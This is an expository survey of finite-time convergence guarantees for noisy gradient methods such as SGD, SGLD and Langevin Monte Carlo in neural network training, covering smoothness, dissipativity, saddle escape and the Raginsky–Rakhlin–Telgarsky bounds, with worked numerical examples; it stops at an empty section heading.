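# Finite-time convergence guarantees for noisy gradient training of neural networks

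## How noisy gradient training works and what a finite-time guarantee promises

Training a neural network means adjusting its numerical weights until a loss function, which measures its errors on a set of examples, becomes small. Practitioners do this in gradient steps, often millions of them. Each step computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the weights a short way along it. The process is noisy because each step normally uses a small random subset of the examples, and some methods deliberately add more random noise. A finite-time (or non-asymptotic) guarantee is a theorem that bounds the error of such a procedure after a stated number of steps, whereas an asymptotic theorem describes only the limit of infinitely many steps.

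Finite-time theorems are easiest to prove when the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, so that any point where the gradient vanishes is a lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not convex. They can have local minima, which are lower than everything nearby but not lowest overall, and saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization* (Naldi, Rando and colleagues, 2026) gives the worst case for nonconvex functions. If all we know about a function on a bounded region is that its slope never exceeds L, any method needs on the order of (L/ε)^d evaluations to come within ε of the minimum, where d is the number of variables. With a maximum slope of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and only 100 weights, that is 10^100 evaluations. Every finite-time theorem about neural networks therefore assumes something more about the loss, the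 starting point or the width of the network (the number of units in a layer). How useful the theorem is in practice depends on whether real networks meet its assumption.

A network with two weights already shows the difficulty. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and it simply multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is

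F(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², with gradient (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)).

*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) begins with this example. The gradient vanishes along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, a saddle where the loss is ½. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), a paper on gradient descent with finite step sizes, uses the same two-weight loss.

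### The update rules

Let w be the vector of the network's d weights, and let F(w) be the average loss over the n training examples. Nearly all the theory concerns four update rules.

| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | w_{k+1} = w_k − η∇F(w_k) |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | w_{k+1} = w_k − ηg_k |
| Langevin Monte Carlo (LMC) | w_{k+1} = w_k − η∇F(w_k) + √(2η/β) ξ_k |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) | w_{k+1} = w_k − ηg_k + √(2η/β) ξ_k |

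Here η is the step size and g_k is the gradient on a random batch of examples. On average g_k equals the true gradient ∇F(w_k), and σ² is the mean squared distance between the two. The vector ξ_k contains d independent standard Gaussian numbers, redrawn at every step. The parameter β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics, because a large β corresponds to a low temperature and little noise.

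Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed SGLD to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters that the data leave plausible, rather than to minimise a loss. They wanted to do this without a pass through the whole dataset at every step. They argued that at small enough steps the Gaussian noise dominates the batch noise, so SGLD behaves like LMC. Batch noise enters through g_k, so its variance per step is proportional to η², while the variance of the Gaussian term is proportional to η. Halving the step size therefore cuts the variance of the batch noise to a quarter, but that of the Gaussian noise only to a half. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type* (2021) stresses that batch noise in machine learning differs in kind from the noise in many theoretical analyses.

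As the step size shrinks, SGLD and LMC approach a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion:

dW(t) = −∇F(W(t)) dt + √(2/β) dB(t),

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous random walk. Over a stretch of time η, Brownian motion changes each coordinate by a Gaussian amount with variance η, which the factor √(2/β) turns into exactly the noise term of LMC. The only approximation in LMC is that it holds the gradient fixed at its starting value during the stretch. That approximation leaves a lasting error. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, work it out for a Gaussian target. With the loss ½w², β = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the diffusion settles to a variance of 1 and LMC to a variance of about 1.05, however long it runs.

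### Why added noise can help

Gradient descent with small steps settles in whichever basin it enters, even if it is a poor one. Gelfand and Mitter (1990), in *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd*, explain that noise is added "to avoid getting trapped in strictly local minima". Over 1/η steps, the Gaussian terms add up to a random displacement with variance 2/β in each weight, whatever the step size η. The gradient usually undoes these displacements, but occasionally enough of them in a row point the same way to carry the weights over the ridge between two basins, and the gradient then pulls them down the other side. The wait for such a crossing grows roughly like exp(β × height of the ridge), so raising β, which weakens the noise, makes escapes much rarer.

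In the long run, the diffusion settles into a balance between two flows. The gradient moves probability downhill, and the noise spreads it from crowded regions to emptier ones. If ρ is the density of the weights, the flows cancel when ρ∇F + (1/β)∇ρ = 0. Dividing by ρ gives ∇log ρ = −β∇F, so ρ is proportional to exp(−βF), which is the Gibbs distribution.

The Gibbs distribution favors low losses much more strongly as β grows. If two points differ in loss by 0.1, the better one has about 2.7 times the density of the worse one at β = 10, and about 22,000 times at β = 100. But a high-dimensional valley has far more volume slightly above its floor than at the floor, which raises the average loss. For a quadratic bowl in d weights, the average loss under the Gibbs distribution exceeds the minimum by exactly d/(2β), however steep the bowl. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*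 (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a similar bound, with an extra logarithmic factor, for a broad class of non-convex losses.

So β has to grow with the number of weights. For a quadratic bowl in a million weights, an average excess of 0.01 needs β = 50 million. At that β, the factor exp(β × height) for a ridge of height 0.1 is e^5,000,000. More generally, Naldi and colleagues note that a large β brings the Gibbs distribution closer to the global minima but may dramatically slow convergence to that distribution. Much of the theory of Langevin methods concerns how to manage this trade-off.

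### Four quantities a theorem can bound

Theorems about noisy training differ in the quantity they bound, and a bound on one may tell us little about another.

The weakest kind of guarantee bounds the size of the gradient. *Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) notes that gradient descent, SGD and their variants come with guarantees of finding a stationary point or a local minimiser. A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight network, the origin is a stationary point with a loss of ½, so a guarantee of this kind can hold even when the network has learned nothing.

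A bound on the training loss is closer to what practitioners want. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves one for deep networks of finite width whose weights follow the Langevin diffusion with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The expected training loss falls exponentially towards a floor, which drops as β and the width grow together. The proof does not require the weights to reach the Gibbs distribution. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) also bounds the training loss at finite time and finite width, but assumes lazy training, where the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at the start of training.

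Other theorems bound the distance from the law of the iterates to the Gibbs distribution. The law is the probability distribution of w_k over all the random choices of the run. If one trained the same network many times with fresh noise, a histogram of the final weights would approximate it. Vempala and Wibisono measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two densities. *On stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics with dependent data streams* (Chau, Moulines and colleagues, 2019) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Its bound for SGLD does not require a convex loss and does not get worse as the number of steps grows.

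Closeness to the Gibbs distribution constrains the probability of every region of weight space, which is more than an optimiser needs. It also doesn't guarantee a low loss, because at small β even an exact sample from the Gibbs distribution can have a high loss. Naldi and colleagues treat sampling and optimisation as separate goals, and derive a bound on the loss directly from a bound on KL divergence. They skip the usual intermediate step through Wasserstein distance, which loosens the bound by large factors.

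Finally there is excess risk: the expected loss on new data, minus the lowest value that any weights achieve. Raginsky and colleagues split it into a sum of three gaps:

- how much worse SGLD does on new data than an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution
- how much worse that draw does on new data than on the training set
- how far the draw's training loss lies above the best achievable loss on new data

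Only the gap between SGLD and the Gibbs draw involves the algorithm. The other two gaps depend only on the Gibbs distribution and the data. Terminology varies. Naldi and colleagues, for example, use "excess risk" for the gap above the minimum of whatever function the algorithm is minimising, which may be the training loss.

Most of these bounds hold for an average over runs. Markov's inequality turns them into a weaker guarantee for a single run. For example, if the average gap is at most 0.01, a single run has at most a 10% chance of a gap of 0.1 or more.

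### The conditions

Smoothness is the condition

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ M‖w − v‖ for all w and v.

The gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, so a gradient computed at one point is still a reasonable approximation a short step away.

Dissipativity is the condition

⟨w, ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b for all w, with m > 0 and b ≥ 0.

Far from the origin, the gradient step pulls the weights back, so noise cannot drive them off to infinity. At a stationary point the left side is zero, which forces ‖w‖² ≤ b/m. All stationary points therefore lie in one ball, which may contain any number of them. Naldi and colleagues give as a standard example a quadratic penalty on the weights plus any function, however bumpy, with a bounded gradient.

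While smoothness and dissipativity constrain the loss, the Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities constrain a distribution π, in this theory usually the Gibbs distribution. The Poincaré inequality with constant C_P is

Var_π(g) ≤ C_P · E_π[‖∇g‖²] for every smooth function g.

When C_P is small, a function can vary a lot under π only if it has a substantial slope where π puts probability. Suppose π consists of two equal clumps separated by a gap that is one unit wide and has a probability of one in a million. Let g be 0 on one clump, 1 on the other, and rise steadily across the gap. Its variance is about ¼ and its average squared slope is one millionth, so C_P must be at least about 250,000. Two deep minima with a high ridge between them produce this kind of distribution. The spectral gap is 1/C_P, and a small spectral gap means that the diffusion takes a long time to settle.

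The log-Sobolev inequality with constant C_LS is

E_π[g² log g²] − E_π[g²] log E_π[g²] ≤ 2C_LS · E_π[‖∇g‖²].

The log-Sobolev inequality bounds entropy where the Poincaré inequality bounds variance, and it is stronger, since it implies the Poincaré inequality with the same constant. The KL divergence from the law ρ of the diffusion to the Gibbs distribution π falls at a rate equal to 1/β times the average of ‖∇log(ρ/π)‖² under ρ. The log-Sobolev inequality makes that average at least 2/C_LS times the divergence, so the divergence shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2t/(βC_LS)). Under the Poincaré inequality alone, Vempala and Wibisono prove a bound with a slower start. It applies to the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, which declines steadily before the exponential phase begins.

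Neither inequality requires a convex loss, since both still hold after any bounded change to the loss. Smoothness and dissipativity together imply the log-Sobolev inequality for the Gibbs distribution, but according to Naldi and colleagues, the inequality's constant may grow exponentially in both β and d.

### From infinitely many steps to a stated number

Older results guarantee that noisy gradient descent eventually finds the global minimum. Gelfand and Mitter's theorem, published in full in 1991, covers gradient steps of size A/k at step k, plus Gaussian noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/(k log log k). If the loss is well behaved, the iterates do not diverge to infinity, and the noise is strong enough relative to the steps, then the weights converge in probability to the set of global minima. The theorem gives no convergence rate, but the schedule gives a sense of the pace.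 The temperature it implies falls like 1/log log k, which is a drop of about a fifth between step one million and step one trillion.

Welling and Teh's case for SGLD was also asymptotic, and they called it "an intuitive argument". Their step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. They tested the method on a two-peaked distribution over two parameters, fitted to 100 data points, and recovered it accurately after a million updates (10,000 sweeps through the data in batches of one). Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) supplied a rigorous limit theory in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. With the best choice of shrinking steps, the mean squared error of SGLD's estimates falls like the number of steps to the power −1/3, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.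 This rate describes behaviour in the limit and does not bound the error at step 10,000.

A finite-time bound has a different look. For LMC with β = 1 and η ≤ 1/(4M²C_LS), Vempala and Wibisono prove that after k steps

KL(law of w_k, π) ≤ exp(−ηk/C_LS) · KL(law of w_0, π) + 8ηdM²C_LS.

The exponential term is the error left over from the poor starting point, and more steps reduce it. The term 8ηdM²C_LS is the error from taking discrete steps, and only a smaller η reduces it. One chooses η to suit the tolerance and then calculates k. With M = 1, C_LS = 1, 100 weights, an initial divergence of 100 and a target of 0.1, the formula gives a step size of about 0.00006 and about 122,000 steps. Raising C_LS to 10 increases the number of steps to about 12 million. Raginsky and colleagues had earlier used similar reasoning to bound the excess risk of SGLD on non-convex losses.

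A bound like this is only as reliable as its constants, and for a real network we are not given M or C_LS. Four kinds of evidence help in judging how useful the theory is for real networks. The first is the proofs themselves, with the conditions each one needs. The second is lower bounds and counterexamples, which show where no better proof is possible or where a condition fails. The third is measurements of the assumed quantities during real training runs, and the fourth is experiments on whether noise helps at all.

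## Proofs that training reaches a point with a small gradient

A bound on the size of the gradient is the weakest of the four kinds of guarantee, but it also requires the weakest assumptions about the loss. It doesn't require dissipativity, added Gaussian noise or a very wide network. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the classical version for SGD with an argument that takes only a few lines. They wrote that convergence proofs for such methods relied on convexity at the time.

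### The descent argument

The proof makes three assumptions. The loss F is smooth with constant M. The batch gradient g_k equals ∇F(w_k) on average, and its variance is at most σ² for all weights. The loss never falls below some fixed value, and Δ is the gap between the initial loss and that value.

Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above a straight-line prediction:

F(v) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v − w⟩ + (M/2)‖v − w‖².

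Now let w be the current weights w_k and v the next ones, w_k − ηg_k, and average over the random batch. The middle term becomes −η‖∇F(w_k)‖². In the last term, the average of ‖g_k‖² is at most ‖∇F(w_k)‖² + σ². If η ≤ 1/M, the gradient part of the last term cancels at most half of the middle term, which leaves

E[F(w_{k+1})] ≤ E[F(w_k)] − (η/2) E[‖∇F(w_k)‖²] + Mη²σ²/2.

So a large gradient forces the loss down, while noise can push it up by at most Mη²σ²/2 per step. Add up this inequality over T steps. The intermediate losses cancel, and the total fall cannot exceed Δ. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

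average over the T steps of E[‖∇F(w_k)‖²] ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Mησ².

The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is a floor that only a smaller step size can lower. The best compromise makes the two equal, with η = √(2Δ/(Mσ²T)), and the bound becomes √(8ΔMσ²/T). For this to be ε², so that the gradient norm is about ε, we need

T = 8ΔMσ²/ε⁴ steps, with η = ε²/(2Mσ²).

The bound covers an average over steps, and the gradient at the last step may be larger than that average. One can't directly identify the step with the smallest gradient, because the exact gradient is not available. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return the weights from a randomly chosen step. To be more confident in a single answer, they run the method several times, estimate the gradient at each output, and use the estimates to choose one.

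### What the formula gives for particular numbers

With Δ = 10, M = 100, σ² = 1 and a target gradient norm of ε = 0.1, the formula gives 80 million steps with a step size of 0.00005. Halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 16, to 1.28 billion. Without noise, the same argument with η = 1/M gives 2ΔM/ε² = 200,000 steps at ε = 0.1, so the noise multiplies the number of steps by 400. Averaging the gradient over a batch of 100 independent examples divides σ² by 100 and reduces the number of steps to 800,000, but the computer still processes 80 million examples.

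The main appeal of the result is that the formula does not contain the number of weights d, since a bound that grew quickly with d would be useless for a network with millions of weights. But d can still affect the bound through the other quantities. The variance σ² adds up the noise in all d coordinates, so if each coordinate's noise stays the same, doubling the number of weights doubles σ² and the number of steps. The constant M also has to hold everywhere, and later sections cover its measured values in real runs.

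### Whether another method could be faster

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that no method can improve on the exponent 4 under these assumptions. In the worst case, any algorithm that gets its information about the loss from noisy gradients needs at least c·ΔMσ²/ε⁴ of them, where c is a fixed number. This holds even if the algorithm is randomised or also receives exact loss values.

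The proof builds a loss whose coordinates form a chain. Only the first coordinate has a non-zero gradient at the start, and each later one gets a non-zero gradient only after the coordinate before it has moved. The overall gradient stays large until the last coordinate has moved. Smoothness and the gap Δ allow a chain of roughly ΔM/ε² coordinates. Arjevani and colleagues then add noise to the gradient entry for the next coordinate, multiplying it by 1/p with a small probability p and setting it to zero otherwise. The noisy gradient is still correct on average, and a variance of σ² allows p to be as small as about ε²/σ². The algorithm therefore needs about σ²/ε² steps per coordinate, and multiplying this by the number of coordinates gives the ε⁻⁴ rate. For convex losses, the number of steps needed without noise and the number needed to average out the noise add instead of multiplying.

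The upper and lower bounds match only up to that constant c, which is tiny. With the explicit constants in the proof, the worked example above gives a chain of 13 coordinates and a lower bound of about 6 gradients, while 80 million steps suffice. At ε = 0.001, the lower bound is about 32 million and the upper bound is 8 quadrillion. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of gradients needed grows as ε shrinks, but it does not show that 80 million steps are necessary at ε = 0.1. The hard losses are also artificial, and the number of weights they need grows as ε shrinks.

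A better exponent is possible if the noisy gradient also changes smoothly, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient of a fixed batch only a little on average. Variance-reduction methods use this property by computing the gradient of one batch at two nearby points. Most of the noise cancels when the two gradients are subtracted, so the difference accurately estimates how the true gradient has changed. These methods need on the order of ε⁻³ gradients, and Arjevani and colleagues prove that this exponent is the best possible under this assumption.

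### Weaker conditions on noise and smoothness

Much of the work since 2013 has relaxed the assumptions. One easy relaxation lets the noise grow with the gradient, so that the variance is at most σ² + κ‖∇F(w)‖² for some constant κ. The extra term only adds to the squared-gradient term that the descent already offsets, and the rest of the proof is unchanged if η ≤ 1/(M(1 + κ)). *Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Descent under Relaxed Assumptions* (2026) describes a bound of the same order in T for an accelerated variant of SGD, under noise that may grow during training and a generalised smoothness condition.

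Generalised smoothness replaces the constant M with M₀ + M₁‖∇F(w)‖, so that the loss may curve more sharply where it is steep. The motivation is empirical, since researchers have seen this pattern in language-model training. Liang and Luo (2026), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points…*, found the exact cost in this setting, up to a constant:

(M₀Δ/ε² + M₁Δ/ε) · ((σ/ε)^{p/(p−1)} + 1).

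Here p, between 1 and 2, describes how heavy the tails of the noise are. The noise's size raised to the power p has an average of at most σ^p. With p = 2, the ordinary bounded-variance case, the rate is still ε⁻⁴. With p = 1.5, it worsens to ε⁻⁵. Their method divides each batch gradient by its length, so a steep region cannot cause a very large step. The constants are large, however. With M₁ = 0 and the worked numbers above, their theorem requires 1.6 million steps with batches of about 205,000 examples, or about 330 billion example gradients.

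Liang and Luo also show that if only the individual examples' losses satisfy generalised smoothness, no finite bound holds for all numbers of weights. They add large linear terms to the examples' losses. Each example's loss then has a large gradient, so the condition allows it arbitrarily large curvature. The linear terms cancel in the average loss, which removes the large gradient but leaves the curvature.

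Practitioners often use Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. In *LongTails*, Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for better convergence bounds and checked every proof with the proof assistant Lean. One result is a guarantee for Adam on smooth nonconvex losses with heavy-tailed noise. Its exponent is the best possible, and equals 4 when the noise has bounded variance.

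### Saddles

None of these bounds guarantees a low loss. The two-weight network has a saddle at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½. Gradient descent started there never moves, yet it meets the guarantee for every ε from the first step. Batch noise would not help, because however many training examples the network had, each one's gradient would contain a factor a or b, so every batch gradient at the origin would be zero. Starting elsewhere does not always avoid the saddle, since gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin from any point with a = −b.

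But the origin is unstable. Along the line a = b = t, a gradient step changes t to t + ηt(1 − t²), so a small t grows by a factor of about 1 + η each step. With η = 0.01, a displacement of one millionth grows to 0.1 in about 1,160 steps. The matrix of second derivatives at the origin has an eigenvalue of −1 in this direction.

In *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015), Ge, Huang and colleagues used this instability to prove that training gets close to a local minimum. They call a loss "strict saddle" if every stationary point that is not a local minimum has a direction of negative curvature. Their algorithm adds a random vector of length 1 to every batch gradient, which guarantees some noise in every direction. For strict saddle losses, under smoothness conditions on the gradient and the second derivatives, the weights come within about √η of a local minimum after roughly 1/η² steps. This step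 count omits a factor polynomial in d, which later work put at d⁴, or 10²⁴ for a million weights.

*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) cut the dependence on d to a power of log d for gradient descent with exact gradients and small random perturbations. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) simplified the proof and extended it to SGD. The target is an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient norm is at most ε and no eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix is below −√(ρε). Here ρ bounds how fast the second derivatives change.

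Where the gradient is larger than ε, the descent argument shows that each step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2M). Near a saddle with a small gradient, the proof compares two runs whose starting points differ slightly along the escape direction. The gap between them grows exponentially, so after about M/√(ρε) steps, times a logarithmic factor, they are far apart and at least one has moved a long way. That run must also have lowered the loss, because the distance gradient descent covers in t steps is at most √(2ηt × the decrease in the loss). The set of starting points that remain stuck is therefore extremely thin, and a random perturbation almost never lands in it.

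During an escape the loss falls by about ε²/M per step on average, up to logarithms. This is the same rate as on a slope, so avoiding saddles adds only logarithmic factors to the number of steps. A factor of log d appears because the stuck region must be thin enough that a random point in d dimensions is likely to miss it. The iterate moves away from the saddle exponentially fast, so a few more steps are enough to make that region much thinner.

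If the gradient for every possible batch is smooth, perturbed SGD reaches a second-order stationary point in about ε⁻⁴ steps, again up to powers of logarithms. Without that condition, the bound grows by a factor of d. For a million weights, this would raise the bound from 80 million steps to 80 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs losses on which plain gradient descent takes exponentially long to get past the saddles, even from fairly natural random starting points. The perturbed version finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. That would be enough in the two-weight network, because every minimum there has zero loss. Jin and colleagues (2019) list other problems with this property, such as filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. If a loss has poor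 local minima, reaching any of them satisfies the guarantee.

### Two results for particular models

Diffusion models generate images and other data by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise. Strasman, Surendran and Le Corff (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models*, applied the descent argument to their training objective. With a step size of C/√k at step k, the expected squared gradient norm at a randomly chosen step is at most

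(2Δ + MC²σ² log(e(T + 1))/B) / (C√(T + 1)),

where B is the batch size and σ² the variance for a single example. The logarithm comes from adding up the squared step sizes, which are proportional to 1/k. The theorem also requires C ≤ 1/M. With the earlier numbers and B = 1, this cap makes the steps so short that the bound needs about 41 billion of them, roughly 500 times as many as the best constant step size.

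The theorem helps in choosing how much weight the training objective gives each noise level. When training samples all noise levels equally often, Strasman and colleagues find that the bound contains the ratio of this weight to the variance of the added noise. This supports making the weight proportional to the variance, as practitioners already do, because the ratio then stays constant, while other choices can make it grow without limit at low noise. But the theorem excludes networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), because their gradients jump. It also bounds only the gradient, so it gives no direct control over how well the model removes noise.

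Even simple networks can violate the smoothness assumption. In the two-weight network, the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix is 299 at a = b = 10 and 29,999 at a = b = 100, and it keeps growing with the weights, so no single M works for the whole plane. The descent argument would work if the weights were known to stay in a bounded region, but many proofs use global smoothness to show that they do.

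Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, avoid this circularity for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. They add to the squared loss a constant λ times a power of half the squared norm of all the weights. If the power is at least the number of layers, this penalty dominates far from the origin and keeps the weights bounded. Nguegnang and colleagues then show that, with suitably shrinking steps, SGD tracks the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. Since the loss falls along such a path, the gradient tends to zero with probability one.

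The theorem gives no rate, so it provides no guarantee after any stated number of steps. It also does not rule out saddles, since the origin remains a stationary point of the two-weight network after the penalty is added. The penalty can also move the minimum far from the target. If the power equals the number of layers, λ has to exceed a threshold, which is √2 for the two-weight network. At that strength, the penalised minimum has ab ≈ 0.26, although the target is 1. A higher power allows any positive λ, and Nguegnang and colleagues used values as small as 0.00001 in experiments on synthetic data. The case without a penalty is still open.

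## Proofs that added noise leads to a global minimum

The descent argument does not rule out training ending in a poor local minimum. The Gaussian noise in SGLD can move the weights out of such a minimum, and Raginsky and colleagues used this to prove a finite-time bound. Their theorem covers any smooth and dissipative loss, however many local minima it has, and bounds the excess risk instead of the gradient. But the bound contains a constant that may grow exponentially with β and d. Most later work tightens the rest of the bound but keeps this constant.

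### The 2017 theorem

Write f(w, z) for the loss of the weights w on a single example z. The theorem has five assumptions:

- A.1: f is never negative, and at w = 0 its value is at most A and its gradient has norm at most B, for every example.
- A.2: f is smooth with constant M for every example.
- A.3: f is dissipative with constants (m, b) for every example.
- A.4: the batch gradient is correct on average, and its variance at w is at most 2δ(M²‖w‖² + B²), for some δ below 1. A random batch of ℓ examples gives δ = 1/ℓ, and the full gradient gives δ = 0.
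- A.5: the starting weights are random, with a bounded density that is positive everywhere, and κ₀ = log E[exp(‖w₀‖²)] is finite. A Gaussian start with variance below ½ in each weight qualifies.

Across all training sets of n examples, let C_P be the largest Poincaré constant of the Gibbs distribution, so that 1/C_P is the smallest spectral gap. If β ≥ max(1, 2/m), the excess risk after k steps is at most on the order of the sum of three errors. The formulas below omit logarithms and factors polynomial in M, 1/m, b, A, B and κ₀.

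| Error | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error: SGLD is not yet an exact Gibbs draw | β(β + d)²C_P · (δ^(1/4) log(1/τ) + τ) | more and smaller steps, larger batches |
| Generalisation gap of a Gibbs draw | (β + d)²C_P/n | more examples |
| Gibbs bias: the draw's training loss exceeds the minimum | d log(β + 1)/β | larger β |

Here τ is a tuning parameter that sets the step size and the number of steps:

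η ≤ (τ/log(1/τ))⁴ and k of order β(β + d)C_P · log⁵(1/τ)/τ⁴.

The theorem requires τ to be below m/(4M²). With M = 10 and m = 0.1, this bound is 0.00025, so the step size can be at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. Raginsky and colleagues suggest batches of at least 1/η examples to offset the batch noise, which here is more than 10¹⁸ examples. No dataset is that large, so one would compute the full gradient at every step, which makes δ zero.

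The tracking error in the table is τ multiplied by β(β + d)²C_P, so reducing it to ε requires τ to be about ε divided by that factor. Substituting this into the formula for k gives a step count proportional to C_P⁵/ε⁴. Halving the target error therefore multiplies the number of steps by 16, and doubling C_P multiplies it by 32.

### How the proof works

The proof begins by showing that SGLD stays close to the Langevin diffusion. Suppose both start from the same random weights, and the diffusion runs for time kη. They differ because SGLD uses a batch gradient and holds it fixed during each step. Girsanov's theorem, a result from stochastic calculus, bounds the KL divergence between two such processes by β/4 times their accumulated squared difference in drift. Smoothness (A.2) limits how much the gradient changes within a step, and A.4 limits the batch noise. Both limits depend on the size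 of the weights, which dissipativity (A.3) keeps bounded on average for the whole run. The resulting divergence is at most

(C₀βδ + C₁η) · kη,

where C₀ and C₁ depend on the constants in the assumptions and on d and β. It grows in proportion to the elapsed time kη. Earlier bounds on the Wasserstein distance grew like η·e^(kη), which at an elapsed time of 100 means a factor of about 10⁴³.

Raginsky and colleagues then convert the KL divergence into a Wasserstein distance. The conversion requires the average of exp(‖W(t)‖²) to be finite along the diffusion, which follows from A.3, A.5 and β ≥ 2/m. It also takes a fourth root, so the distance shrinks only like η^(1/4). Halving the distance therefore requires a step size 16 times smaller, which explains the 1/τ⁴ in the step count.

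The next step is to show that the diffusion approaches the Gibbs distribution. The proof tracks V(w) = exp(mβ‖w‖²/4). Dissipativity makes V fall on average outside a ball of squared radius R² = 4(b + d/β)/m, so weights that leave the ball soon return. Inside the ball, the proof uses only how much the loss can vary, which is at most MR²/2 + BR + A by A.1 and A.2. The resulting bound on C_P is roughly exp(β(MR²/2 + BR + A)), which is the source of the exponential constant.

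A second inequality uses C_P to give a log-Sobolev constant C_LS of at most about C_P · 6M(β + d)/m for large β. The KL divergence from the diffusion to the Gibbs distribution, which is finite at the start by Assumption A.5, then falls like exp(−2t/(βC_LS)). A time of βC_LS log(1/τ) is therefore enough to bring the diffusion close to the Gibbs distribution. This time is fixed first, and η is then chosen small enough for SGLD to track the diffusion that long. Since the gradient grows at most linearly with the weights (A.1 and A.2), distributions that are close in Wasserstein distance also have similar average loss.

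What remains concerns only the Gibbs distribution. To show that a Gibbs draw has a low training loss, the proof writes the average loss as (entropy − log Λ)/β, where Λ is the integral of exp(−βF). Dissipativity bounds the average of ‖w‖² by (b + d/β)/m, and no distribution with a given average squared norm has more entropy than a Gaussian. Smoothness means that the loss cannot rise faster than a quadratic bowl around its lowest point, which gives a lower bound on Λ. Together they show that the average training loss exceeds the minimum by at most

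(d/2β) · log((eM/m)(bβ/d + 1)).

Finally, the draw must do well on new data. If we replace one training example, the training loss changes by only 1/n times the difference between two examples' losses. By the log-Sobolev inequality, a small change in the slope of the loss moves the Gibbs distribution only a small distance. The expected loss on any example therefore changes by at most

4(M²(b + d/β)/m + B²) · βC_LS/n.

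If an algorithm's output hardly depends on any single training example, it cannot fit that example much better than a new one, so the same expression bounds the generalisation gap. When training uses each example only once, SGLD minimises the expected loss on new data directly, and the generalisation term drops out of the bound.

### What the constants amount to

With M = 10, m = 0.1 and b = 1, the formula gives a Gibbs bias of 0.1 when β is about 50d. That is 5,000 for 100 weights and about 6 billion for the smallest GPT-2 language model, which has 124 million weights. For a quadratic bowl, β would only need to be 5d. The difference comes from the logarithm in the formula, which is about 9.5 here.

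Such values of β have a drastic effect on C_P. In general, Raginsky and colleagues estimate C_P as exp(Õ(β + d)), where the Õ hides constants and logarithms. Their proof gives the exponent explicitly:

(2/m)(M + B)(bβ + d) + β(A + B).

Even in the most favourable case, A = B = 0, the exponent for 100 weights is 1,020,000, so the bound on C_P is about 10^443,000. The step count contains C_P⁵, and the bound raised to that power has about 2.2 million digits. For the model with 124 million weights, the bound on C_P alone has about 550 billion digits.

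Raginsky and colleagues call this estimate "very conservative". With 100 weights, the ball in the proof has a radius of about 6.4, and the proof allows the loss to vary by 204 inside it, whereas real networks usually start with a loss of order 1. But a smaller variation would not make the bound useful at this β, because even a variation of 1 gives e^5,000, or about 10^2,171.

They also apply the theorem to learning from n examples. With τ = 1/n and β of order log n, the excess risk falls like 1/log n, and the number of steps is a power of n times a factor exponential in d. Halving the excess risk therefore requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. If every step uses fresh examples, the number of steps grows like exp(d + 1/ε) for a target error ε.

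They conclude that applying the theorem requires a better bound on C_P, one that exploits the structure of the particular problem and is polynomial in d or independent of it. An exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several local minima, so the hope concerns d. Their example replaces the loss with a smoothed version, for which C_P is at most

e^(4βγR²)/(βγ),

where γ and R are adjustable. This contains no d, but the smoothing has a cost. A draw from the new Gibbs distribution is a draw from the old one, restricted to a ball of radius R, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/(βγ) in each weight. The bound is moderate only if βγR² is around 1 or less. At βγR² = 1, the noise moves the weights by about √d times the radius of the ball, so the draw says little about where the good weights are.

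### Faster rates

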